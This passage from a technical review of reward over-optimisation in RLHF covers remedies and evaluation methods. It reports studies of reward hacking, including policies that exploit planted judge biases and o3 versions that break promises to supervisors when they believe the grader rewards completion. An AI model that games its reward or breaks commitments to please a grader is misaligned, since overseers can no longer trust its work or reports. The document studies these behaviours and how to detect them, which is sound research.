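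Many rubrics state the same requirement in several ways. If three criteria all reward a clear structure and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, the chance that all three are dropped together is only 12.5%. A variant called block dropout groups similar criteria and drops them as a unit, which raises that chance to 50%. In the main comparison, it added another 1.5 points on science and 0.8 on medicine.

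The smaller gains are uncertain because every setting except the 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions had just one training run. In that setting, one run with ordinary dropout averaged 26.2% and a repeat averaged 23.1%, about the same as the 23.2% without dropout. Block dropout did better than ordinary dropout in one pair of runs and worse in the other. The seven-point gain on science is more convincing because it is larger than this variation and smaller models also improved on science.

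### Planting a known bias

Researchers can avoid some of the doubt about judges by planting a known flaw in the reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using a testbed called CHERRL. The proxy score is an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer has a chosen feature. They used four features: certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a particular format. They also recorded the judge's score without the bonus, so they knew exactly how much of the proxy score came from the planted bias.

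They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each bias on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions. The model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. In the other two, it did not learn to exploit blessings in the instruction-following task or the special format in the health task before training ended.

When exploitation began depended on how the feature was related to success early in training. Wang, Hao and colleagues measured this with an odds ratio, the odds that a successful answer had the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. In the instruction-following task, exploitation began at step 116 for the chosen words (ratio 1.09), step 301 for the format (0.86) and step 478 for self-praise (0.53). In the health runs, too, exploitation began earlier when the ratio was higher. Ordinary training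 probably makes a feature more common if good answers already tend to have it, which gives the policy more chances to receive the bonus. With only six runs, the pattern is suggestive, though it also held with larger and smaller bonuses.

Exploitation harmed the models' abilities as well as their scores. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Some of the affected models showed little harm on a general chat benchmark graded by a language model, perhaps because that judge also gave higher scores for the same habits.

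CHERRL also provides a test for methods that detect exploitation. An AI agent that read the training logs, without access to the separate scores, identified exploitation in all six runs. The best version of the agent placed the start of exploitation within 16 steps of the reference point in five runs and was off by 82 steps in the sixth. All six runs contained exploitation, so this result doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

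### Policies that work out what the grader wants

In these experiments, a policy can find a rewarded habit by chance and repeat it without any representation of a judge. A more capable model might infer what the grader (whatever process scores its outputs) rewards and aim for that. Gao and colleagues left out this adversarial kind of Goodhart's law because their models were too weak to show it.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. It is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour whether a model is trying to please its grader or its users, because both usually want the same thing. The researchers therefore made two copies of each version and trained both on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's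 documents, the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If the two copies then write code in different styles, the difference shows whose preference the model follows.

A capable model might disbelieve preferences stated in the prompt or recognise a test, so the researchers did not simply state them there. They also had to make the grader's preferences conflict with someone else's, because in early trials with only one side's preference, models often assumed that everyone else wanted the same thing.

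Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

In one test of honesty, a model promises a supervisor that it will not use a file-editing tool, then finds that it can finish the work only by using it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards completing the task and that leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the opposite.

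| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

When the model believed that the grader rewarded completion, its odds of breaking a promise roughly doubled in the early version and rose by a factor of nearly 70 in the late one. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

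In tests on models trained to please a known party, the method identified the right party in most cases. It struggled with a model trained to please users, which seemed to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The method also relies on artificial beliefs, and the documents may have changed other things besides those beliefs. Both sets of documents made the early version of o3 break promises less often than before, perhaps because they drew so much attention to honesty.

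Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that a policy can keep pursuing reward in situations where it has never received that particular reward. Training that rewards cheating appears to strengthen this tendency. In a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that had learned to cheat on coding tests, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, the shift was 15 points in the version that had learned to cheat and 2 in the original. These results don't show over-optimisation directly, because the study did not track true quality against a proxy score.

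## Experiments on delaying the decline

A remedy for over-optimisation can raise the peak in true quality, delay the peak, or reduce the decline after it, as randomly dropping rubric criteria did. A remedy that only slows training can easily be mistaken for an improvement. If it halves the speed at which the policy changes, the policy may look better after 1,000 steps only because it has not gone as far past the peak. Stopping at step 500 without the remedy would have given the same result. Plotting the gold score against KL divergence instead of training steps distinguishes slower training from a real improvement, because slower training leaves that curve unchanged.

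### The KL penalty

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not change the curve of gold score against KL divergence, so it worked like stopping training early. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that, with a single small reward model trained on noisy labels, a KL penalty strong enough to prevent the decline (β = 0.2) also lowered the final gold score considerably.

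The penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't correct any of the proxy's errors. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge" for this reason, and notes that some recent large training runs omit it. One of those runs used rule-based rewards, though, so it is weak evidence that developers can drop the penalty when optimising a learned reward model.

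*ARMOR* (2026) tested the KL penalty at the stage where over-optimisation begins, measuring distance from the best policy found so far, and concluded that it fails at both ordinary and extreme strengths. At ordinary strength, it barely penalises a policy for dropping answers, because the usual KL divergence is averaged over what the new policy writes. If a policy used to spread its answers evenly over 100 possibilities and now spreads them evenly over only ten of those, the divergence is just log 10, or 2.3 nats. At extreme strength (β = 1), the penalty discourages all changes alike, including good ones.

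Changing the reference policy for the penalty during training gives a different result. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes "reference resets", in which training pauses at intervals and the current policy becomes the new reference. By the formula behind DPO, if each round reaches its optimum, it multiplies an answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(reward/β), so two rounds give the same policy as a penalty of β/2 measured from the original reference. Weakening the penalty on a schedule should therefore, in theory, work as well as resetting. In the experiments, the schedule beat a fixed penalty, but resets gave a better trade-off between KL and gold score than either. The paper attributes this to resets holding the policy near the good region it has already found.

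This conflicts with Wolf and colleagues' study of repeated rounds, in which policies that continued training from their latest version did worst. The penalty in that study was very weak (β = 0.0001), so the policies had probably gone well past the peak before each new round began, and resetting the reference at that point would preserve the damage.

### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same answer. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same comparisons with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways:

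mean = (R₁ + … + R_k) / k

worst case = min(R₁, …, R_k)

variance-penalised = mean − λ × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the k scores from their mean, and λ sets the weight of the penalty for disagreement. Here is an invented example with three reward models and λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Three scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short and correct | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
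| B: off-topic, overrated by one model | 5.0, 1.2, 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| C: padded, overrated by all three | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.00 |

If only A and B are available, the mean picks B, while the other two rules pick A. If C is available, all three rules pick it, because the models agree.

Taking the minimum also requires the models' scores to be on a common scale. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so one model might score every answer to a prompt three points lower than the others do, and the minimum would then always be that model's score. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues prevented this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

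Coste and colleagues used reward models of 44 million parameters, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. With best-of-n at n = 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single model, or about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to over-optimisation, but the worst-case and variance-penalised rules showed no decline. Because the comparison uses final scores, some of the 75% gain comes from avoiding a decline rather than reaching a higher peak. The test stopped at 8.4 nats, so a later decline is possible.

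In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of quality, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large. With noisy labels, disagreement within the ensemble grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised the mean, but only by about 20% under the variance-penalised rule. One would expect this if the policy had been exploiting individual models' errors.

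Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using comparisons made by people. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, from five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning seeds each. These models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

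Ensembles worked better when their reward models were pretrained separately. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n with five separately pretrained reward models beat the starting policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. The evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. In reinforcement learning, its score still fell in some runs, most often with single models and least often with separately pretrained ensembles. A PaLM 2 judge that had not seen those comparisons found more decline, so the first evaluator probably shared some of the reward models' errors.

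Eisenstein and colleagues also found habits that every member of an ensemble rewarded. The share of chatbot replies containing a list rose from about 8% in the human comparisons to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. They suggest that members disagree about borderline answers, where the training data leads them to different scores, but extrapolate in the same way to answers unlike any in the data. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a formal basis for this by showing that, as an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, the resulting policy approaches the one that true quality would produce, whereas a shared bias makes it approach the policy that the biased average would produce.

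### More cautious selection at answer time

Best-of-n has only one setting, n, which controls both the chance of finding a good answer and the exposure to the reward model's errors. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that its shortfall from a good comparison policy is at most about

C × log(1/ε) / n + ε√n

where scores run from 0 to 1 and constant factors are left out. Here ε is the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on the starting policy's answers. C measures how rarely the starting policy gives the answers that the comparison policy favours. Drawing more answers shrinks the C/n term, since a good answer is more likely to be among them. It increases the ε√n term, since an answer with a huge error is more likely to be among them too.

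Ignoring the logarithm, the best n grows in proportion to (C/ε)^(2/3). If a developer cuts ε to an eighth, the best n rises fourfold and the guaranteed shortfall falls to a quarter, whereas the best possible method would cut the shortfall to an eighth. Best-of-n can match that method only if no answer is much more probable under the comparison policy than under the starting one. This condition is easy to satisfy when answers are either right or wrong. If the starting policy is right 10% of the time, a policy that gives only its right answers makes each of them ten times as probable.

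Huang and colleagues propose a method that doesn't always take the top answer. It gives each answer the weight

max(0, (score − threshold) / β)

and sets the threshold so that the weights average 1. For four answers scoring 3, 2, 1 and 0 with β = 1, the threshold is 0.67 and the chances of selection are 58%, 33%, 8% and zero. One freak answer among thousands therefore has little chance of selection, whereas best-of-n always picks it. This is the ideal policy for a chi-squared penalty, the kind Laidlaw and colleagues used in training.

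With 8,192 answers per school mathematics problem and the smallest of four reward models, best-of-n ended 5.6% below the starting policy's accuracy, while the cautious method ended 0.9% above it, which is within the margin of error. With the largest reward model, best-of-n gained 13.1% and the cautious method 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant, and the comparison gave the cautious method an advantage because the researchers tuned β but held n at 8,192. There is good evidence that the cautious method prevents a collapse when the reward model is poor, but only weak evidence that it raises peak performance.

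Another option is to keep best-of-n and choose n well. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that, under their assumptions, expected quality rises throughout, falls throughout or changes direction only once as n grows. A developer who finds a peak therefore doesn't need to check larger values of n for a higher one.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, replaces each proxy score by its percentile u, between 0 and 1. The winner's percentile has density n × u^(n−1), so if q(u) is the average quality at percentile u, the expected quality is the integral of q(u) × n × u^(n−1). Setting its derivative with respect to n to zero gives

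∫ q(u) × (1 + n log u) × u^(n−1) du = 0

and the algorithm solves this numerically. Suppose that q(u) = u − 0.5u²⁰, so that quality rises up to about the 89th percentile and falls to 0.5 at the very top. Expected quality is then n/(n + 1) − 0.5n/(n + 20). It is 0.48 for a single answer, peaks at 0.75 for n = 8 and drops to 0.57 for n = 100.

HedgeTune requires true-quality scores for a sample of answers, which in practice come from a stronger judge or reward model. Khalaf and colleagues tested it on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each, using the same gold model as Coste and colleagues, and it found the peak whenever there was one. Some proxies' scores conflicted with the gold model's throughout, and for those proxies the best choice was not to select at all. HedgeTune locates the existing peak but does not change the proxy.

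### Fresh labels and updated reward models

New labels can correct the proxy. In the first of four rounds run by Wolf and colleagues, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 nats and fell below the starting policy's level. When they restarted the policy each round, the fourth-round gold score stayed above that level even at high KL, so the new labels changed how the gold score varied with KL and didn't just slow the growth in KL.

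Pooling the labels from all rounds helped most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. Part of the advantage came from having more data, because a random sample of the pool, no bigger than one round's labels, did worse. But a reward model trained only on the latest round's labels also avoided the collapse, with no more labels than the first round had. This suggests that labels covering the policy's current outputs matter too.

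Averaging 70-million-parameter reward models from successive rounds gave little benefit over using only the latest one. With 160 million parameters, these ensembles came close to the results of pooling. When each round started from a blend of the previous policy's initial and final weights, average scores improved steadily, but policies that had over-optimised badly did not recover.

Collecting labels every round is expensive. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update the reward model at every training step without new labels. Their method, R2M, feeds the policy's internal activations for each answer into the reward model. It then trains a small part of the reward model to widen the gap between the scores of the answers it already ranked highest and lowest in each group. Compared with ordinary training, R2M raised the win rate on AlpacaEval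 2, a chat benchmark, by 5.2 to 8.0%, and by 2.9 to 6.1% after a correction for length.

Those gains don't show whether R2M raised the peak or moved it later. Also, the new training pairs come from the reward model's own ranking, so if the model ranks a padded answer above a correct one, the update strengthens that preference.

### Correcting one bias can shift exploitation to another

A narrower remedy is to remove a known bias from the reward, but this can introduce other problems. When Lamparth and colleagues tried a length penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, while stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Confidence also became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. A likely reason is that a length penalty discourages caveats, which add words, and reward models already tend to score confident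 answers higher.

They call this "reward bias substitution", and they proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule it out, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Their proof uses four cases that differ only in the starting policy. Because the reward model, correction and test answers are the same, every such test gives the same results in all four cases. But after optimisation, one case is a clean success, one improves quality while increasing another bias, one shifts to another bias without improving quality, and one overcorrects and lowers quality.

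One study re-tested a published length correction on five reward models and found that it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, the correction made the four strongest reward models favour shorter answers. With one reward model, best-of-n accuracy on school mathematics dropped by 3.6 percentage points. The study also surveyed 30 published bias corrections, and none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting exploitation elsewhere or overcorrecting.

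Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising at least two different starting policies against the corrected reward and tracking length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. This can detect a shift to another bias only if the developer has thought to measure it.

### The remedies compared

No result in the table comes from human raters. Only the rows for cautious selection and the length penalty use questions with known answers.

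| Remedy | Study | What it needs | Result | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong KL penalty | Coste and colleagues | A starting policy and a well-chosen β | No decline, but lower final quality | Gold model |
| Reference resets | *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Periodic pauses in training | Better trade-off between KL and quality than a weaker penalty | Gold model |
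| Cautious ensemble with a weak KL penalty | Coste and colleagues | Five fine-tuned reward models | No decline within the range tested | Gold model |
| Separately pretrained ensemble | Eisenstein and colleagues | Five pretraining runs | Win rate of 90% against 85.3% for one model; shared errors remain | Larger reward model |
| Cautious selection | Huang, Block and colleagues | Many samples and a tuned β | Prevents a 5.6% loss with a poor reward model; little difference with good ones | Correct answers |
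| Choosing n | Khalaf and colleagues | True-quality scores for a sample | Stops at the peak | Gold model |
| Repeated rounds with pooled labels | Wolf and colleagues | New labels every round | Higher quality and a much smaller decline | Gold model |
| Reward model updated during training | Huang, Xia and colleagues | The policy's internal activations | Win rate up by 5.2 to 8.0% | AlpacaEval 2 |
| Length penalty | Lamparth and colleagues | A known bias | Answers 17% shorter; factual accuracy down from 56% to 41% | Correct answers |

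## Finding the turning point with held-out data

Even with these remedies, a developer has to decide when to stop optimising. They can't rely on the proxy score for this, because it usually keeps rising after true quality has peaked. They need a second measure that was not used in training, and the failures it can detect depend on what they held out.

Suppose a company trains a chatbot to answer questions about its software, using a reward model trained on raters' comparisons. The company could hold out any of the following.

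| Held out | In the example | Failure it can reveal | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | New questions, graded by the same reward model | The policy memorised answers to its training questions | The reward model overrates long answers to every question |
| Preference labels | Comparisons that the reward model never saw | The reward model learned quirks of its own training comparisons | The raters themselves overrate long answers |
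| A judge | A model from another developer | The policy exploits errors peculiar to the training reward model | Both models make the same error |
| A task | Questions about a product absent from training | The gains depend on the training task | The same flaw inflates scores on both tasks |
| Outcomes | Whether the advice fixed the customer's problem | Answers please raters and judges but don't work | Harm that the company doesn't record |

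The company can also combine these checks, for example by having a different judge grade answers to new questions. Outcomes are the hardest to game, but they arrive slowly, and customers who give up may never report back. Researchers therefore often use mathematics or programming problems, where they can immediately check whether an answer is correct.

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons takes the least compute of any check, because it doesn't require training a policy. But those comparisons usually contain answers from the old policy or from other models, so they may include few of the unusually high-scoring answers that optimisation searches for.

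Suppose a reward model ranks all answers correctly, except that one in every 1,000 answers from the starting policy is worthless and gets the highest score. About 0.2% of random pairs include a worthless answer, so the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs is about 99.8%. But best-of-1,000 sampling selects a worthless answer whenever at least one of the 1,000 is worthless, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

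Held-out accuracy would be enough if random noise were the reward model's only flaw. In the noise model from the theory section,

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√a) / π

where a is the shrinkage factor, the share of an answer's score advantage that is real. An accuracy of 75% means that a is 0.5, and an accuracy of 90% means that it is about 0.9.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether accuracy is as informative in practice. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They used each reward model in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. They then measured the regret of each policy optimised for a proxy, which is how far it falls short of a policy optimised directly for the gold score.

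More accurate proxies generally produced better policies. The rank correlation between proxy accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But proxies with similar accuracy could lead to very different regret. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell under heavy optimisation, while with another it fell for nearly every proxy. The ten reward models differed mainly in label noise, so reward models from different developers might vary even more.

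Wen, Lou and colleagues found that testing the reward model on answers from the policy about to be optimised did not consistently help. The correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for reinforcement learning. The quality of the answers mattered more than which model wrote them. For reinforcement learning, the most informative pairs combined a top-ranked answer with a middling one, probably because training moves the policy towards answers of that quality. The test answers came from the policy before optimisation, so the result isn't evidence against collecting comparisons from later checkpoints.

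### Benchmarks that predict over-optimisation

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for held-out comparisons that would predict over-optimisation better. They studied 14 open reward models on mathematics problems, where they could check the answers. Two policies each wrote 1,024 answers to each of 500 problems. For each reward model, the researchers fitted the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues to the proxy score and to true accuracy, then calculated

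γ = area between the two curves / area under the true-quality curve

A reward model with a γ of 0 tracks true quality perfectly. Reward models with a lower γ did better on a separate set of problems from the Chinese college entrance exam, and generally produced better policies in reinforcement learning. But measuring γ for one reward model requires scoring more than 500,000 answers, so the researchers tried 16 less demanding test designs. The table gives r², the share of the variation in γ that a test explains, for five of them.

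| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | r² |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from a GPT-4 version without RLHF | 0.01–0.03 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from the same GPT-4 version | 0.11–0.18 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.60–0.82 |
| Three, in different styles, from GPT-4o | Three, in different styles, from GPT-4o | 0.32–0.41 |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.84–0.94 |

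The top row follows the mathematics part of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for reward models, and gives almost no information about γ. The correct answers there are human solutions that average 219 tokens and skip steps, while the incorrect answers are much longer, so a reward model can pass by preferring short answers. In the bottom row, a reward model passes only if it ranks all three correct answers above all three incorrect ones.

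The best figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Kim and colleagues compared 16 designs on only 14 reward models. The design that best predicted γ did not best predict the results of reinforcement learning. One design with an r² near 0.9 for γ had an r² of only 0.74 for those results, while another reached 0.83. The researchers see this as another example of Goodhart's law, and advise using γ to check a benchmark rather than as the target when designing one.

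A good benchmark can help a developer choose a reward model, but it doesn't locate the turning point in a particular training run. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) say the gold standard is to run the full training process and test the resulting model, but that this is too expensive for comparing many reward models. A developer who is already training a policy can take measurements during training.

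### A step-by-step procedure

1. Before training, set aside two sets of prompts and choose a held-out measure, such as human raters' choices between the policy's answer and a fixed reference answer. Use neither set for training.
2. Save checkpoints of the policy, including the starting version. Spacing them evenly by d, the square root of the KL divergence, suits the formulas of Gao and colleagues better than spacing them by training steps.
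3. Have every checkpoint answer all the prompts in the first set, and score the answers with both the proxy and the held-out measure.
4. Plot both scores against d.
5. Check whether the held-out score falls after its highest point by more than noise could explain.
6. Keep the checkpoint with the highest held-out score.
7. Use the second set to compare that checkpoint with the starting policy and with the last checkpoint.

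At step 4, only a fall in the held-out curve suggests that the policy has passed the turning point. Separation between the two curves is not enough reason to stop, because in the noise model the gap keeps widening while quality rises. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, does treat this gap as the measure of over-optimisation, much as γ does.

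Step 7 is necessary because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. Suppose that ten checkpoints are equally good, each with a true win rate of 60% against the reference answers, and that raters judge 500 answers from each. The standard error is then 2.2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten measured win rates will be about 63.4% on average. The last checkpoint's measured win rate will average 60%, so the data will show an apparent decline of about 3.4 points on average.

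A fresh set of prompts removes this bias because its errors did not affect the choice of checkpoint. If the apparent decline disappears on the second set, the developer should conclude that the curve is roughly flat and not use that set to choose another checkpoint. Doing so would turn it into another selection set, and even milder reuse gradually makes it less independent.

The developer rarely needs to find the exact peak, since the curve tends to be flat there. The aim is to detect a decline large enough to matter, and the number of labels needed depends on the size of that decline.

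### How many labels are enough?

Suppose that the developer wants to detect a drop in win rate from 60% to 55%. The usual convention allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and asks for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The number of labels required for each checkpoint is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / difference²

where 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the power. If the two checkpoints answer different prompts, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.4875. The squared difference is 0.0025, so n is about 1,530. Detecting a drop half as large would take about four times as many.

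The developer can reduce this by giving both checkpoints the same prompts. Some questions are easy for both and others hard for both, and a paired comparison cancels out that shared difficulty. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the variance for this design, which here is

0.4875 − 2 × ρ × √(0.24 × 0.2475)

where ρ is the correlation between the two checkpoints' results on the same prompt.

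| Design | Correlation | Labels per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | None | 1,531 |
| Same prompts | 0.3 | 1,072 |
| Same prompts | 0.5 | 766 |
| Same prompts | 0.7 | 460 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the two checkpoints get different results on only about a quarter of the prompts. The better one wins where the other loses on 14.8% of prompts, and the reverse happens on 9.8%. The remaining prompts don't help show which checkpoint is better.

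Kotawala examined 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run may be more alike than these pairs of different models, but a developer can measure their correlation in a small pilot.

Sample-size calculators are easy to misuse here. For three of the five tools and formulas that Kotawala checked, multiplying the output by 1 − ρ gives a number that is off by a factor of two. For win rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation ρ of 0.3, this shortcut gives 515 prompts instead of the correct 1,028.

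All these figures are for a single comparison chosen in advance. If the developer tests nine checkpoints against a tenth and applies the simplest correction for multiple tests, which divides the 5% false-alarm rate by nine, each comparison needs about two-thirds more labels. The developer therefore needs fewer human labels if an automatic judge scores the whole curve and people judge only the two or three checkpoints in step 7, provided the automatic judge is good enough to identify the right candidates.

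### Noise that a smooth curve hides

The labels in the formula must be independent. Raters' labels for answers to five paraphrases of one question provide less information than labels for answers to five separate questions. For this reason, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, with all their paraphrases, when it estimates the margin of error. It also runs a null test that compares two sets of answers from the same model, where any difference must be noise. A developer could run this test on one checkpoint before interpreting a difference between two checkpoints.

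The paper also cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If so, an evaluation designed to detect a five-point difference could reliably detect only differences of about 8 to 12 points.

A training curve can look more reliable than it is. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which arises because a model gives different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the particular sample of questions in the test. A training curve tests every checkpoint on the same questions, so its visible fluctuations come from prediction noise alone. Even a smooth curve might have peaked at a different checkpoint if the test had used different questions.

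Prediction noise is often the larger of the two, and averaging reduces it. Wang compared two training runs on 500 programming tasks. With pairing alone, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5 standard errors, which is strong evidence of a difference. Averaging neighbouring checkpoints would also make a decline within one run easier to detect, though the peak would be harder to locate precisely. This adds little work if software checks the answers, but if people do, they must label every extra answer.

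### EvalStop: stopping after two declines

Some developers want to stop a run automatically. The stopping rule by Karwowski and colleagues requires a bound on the angle between proxy and true reward, and using the self-internalisation gap requires a sound rubric. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler rule for cloud services that run many customers' training jobs. The service ends a job after its held-out score falls at two evaluations in a row, and keeps the best checkpoint.

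They compared this rule with a loss-based rule, which stops a job when its training loss is no longer improving much, and with stopping every RLHF job 65% of the way through. In the table, precision is the share of stopped jobs that had a decline, and recall is the share of jobs with a decline that the rule stopped. The false-positive rate is the share of jobs without a decline that the rule stopped.

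| Rule | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive declines | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Loss stops improving | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Stop all RLHF jobs at 65% | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

These results come from a simulator, and no language model was trained. The researchers programmed 60% of the simulated RLHF jobs to peak between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then get worse, and the rest to keep improving apart from noise. Both groups had the same kind of loss curve, so the loss-based rule had no useful information for telling them apart. The comparison confirms that the two-declines rule works on curves of the expected shape, but it doesn't show how often real training runs produce such curves.

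The simulated score fell by 0.10 to 0.30 after its peak, but real declines can be much smaller. In the rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the HealthBench score under the weak judge fell by only 0.016, about 5% of its peak value. When Zhang, Sun and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the noise in each evaluation to 0.12, precision dropped to 81% and recall to 70%.

None of the simulated RLHF jobs improved and then levelled off, as a real one might. On a flat curve with independent noise, any three consecutive scores have a one-in-six chance of being in descending order. Over ten evaluations, the rule has about a 77% chance of stopping the job. This does little harm if quality has stopped improving for good, since the service keeps the best checkpoint and saves computing time. But the stop doesn't prove over-optimisation.

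The rule also requires frequent testing. In the simulator, testing after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computation. Testing after every 30% saved less than 1%, because few jobs then had time for two declines after the peak. Zhang, Sun and colleagues say the main missing check is to replay the rule on records of real training runs.

### Changing format and content separately

A developer can also look for signs that the policy is exploiting the judge used in training. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, do this by editing the policy's answers and watching how the judge's score changes. Their software makes five versions of an answer with a different format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings, while keeping the meaning and the approximate length. It makes five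 more by paraphrasing the answer or extracting its key information, while keeping the format. If F is the average drop in score from the format changes and C is the average drop from the content changes, the test statistic is

G = F / (F + C + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The test flags an answer if G exceeds a threshold, set at 0.6 in the main experiments.

For one good summary, F is 0.08 and C is 0.15, so G is about 0.35 and the test doesn't flag it. For a repetitive summary full of headings and bullet points, F is 0.31 and C is −0.12, because the judge preferred the paraphrases. G is then about 1.6, although the paper describes it as lying between 0 and 1. G stays in that range only if neither average is negative.

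The content versions must also pass a check that they mean much the same as the original, so a judge that scored only meaning would barely change its score for either kind of edit. Both F and C would be close to zero, and G would depend mostly on noise.

Akter and colleagues combined the stress test with two other detectors, one that tracks how well the judge's scores agree with human ratings and one that looks for invalid reasoning. On 1,200 examples labelled by people, the combination had a precision of 71.7% and a recall of 75.2%. Without the stress test, precision was 68.1% and recall was 70.8%, so the stress test added about four points to each. The paper's headline figures, 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall, come from just one setting, in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to write summaries with GPT-4 as the judge.

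The paper also reports a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% for games and simulated robots. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same figures for a set of six detectors, some of which compare the proxy reward directly with the true one. These figures are therefore not evidence that the method of changing format and content separately works. Chatbot developers also have no true reward to compare with the proxy.

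Used alone, the stress test caught 76% of the cases in which a policy exploited formatting, but only 14% of confident falsehoods, 12% of sycophantic answers and 18% of invented citations. A judge that fails to detect a false claim in one format will also miss it in another. The detector that compares the judge with human ratings caught 67 to 71% of these cases, so it is worth continuing to collect some human labels even when the stress test finds nothing.

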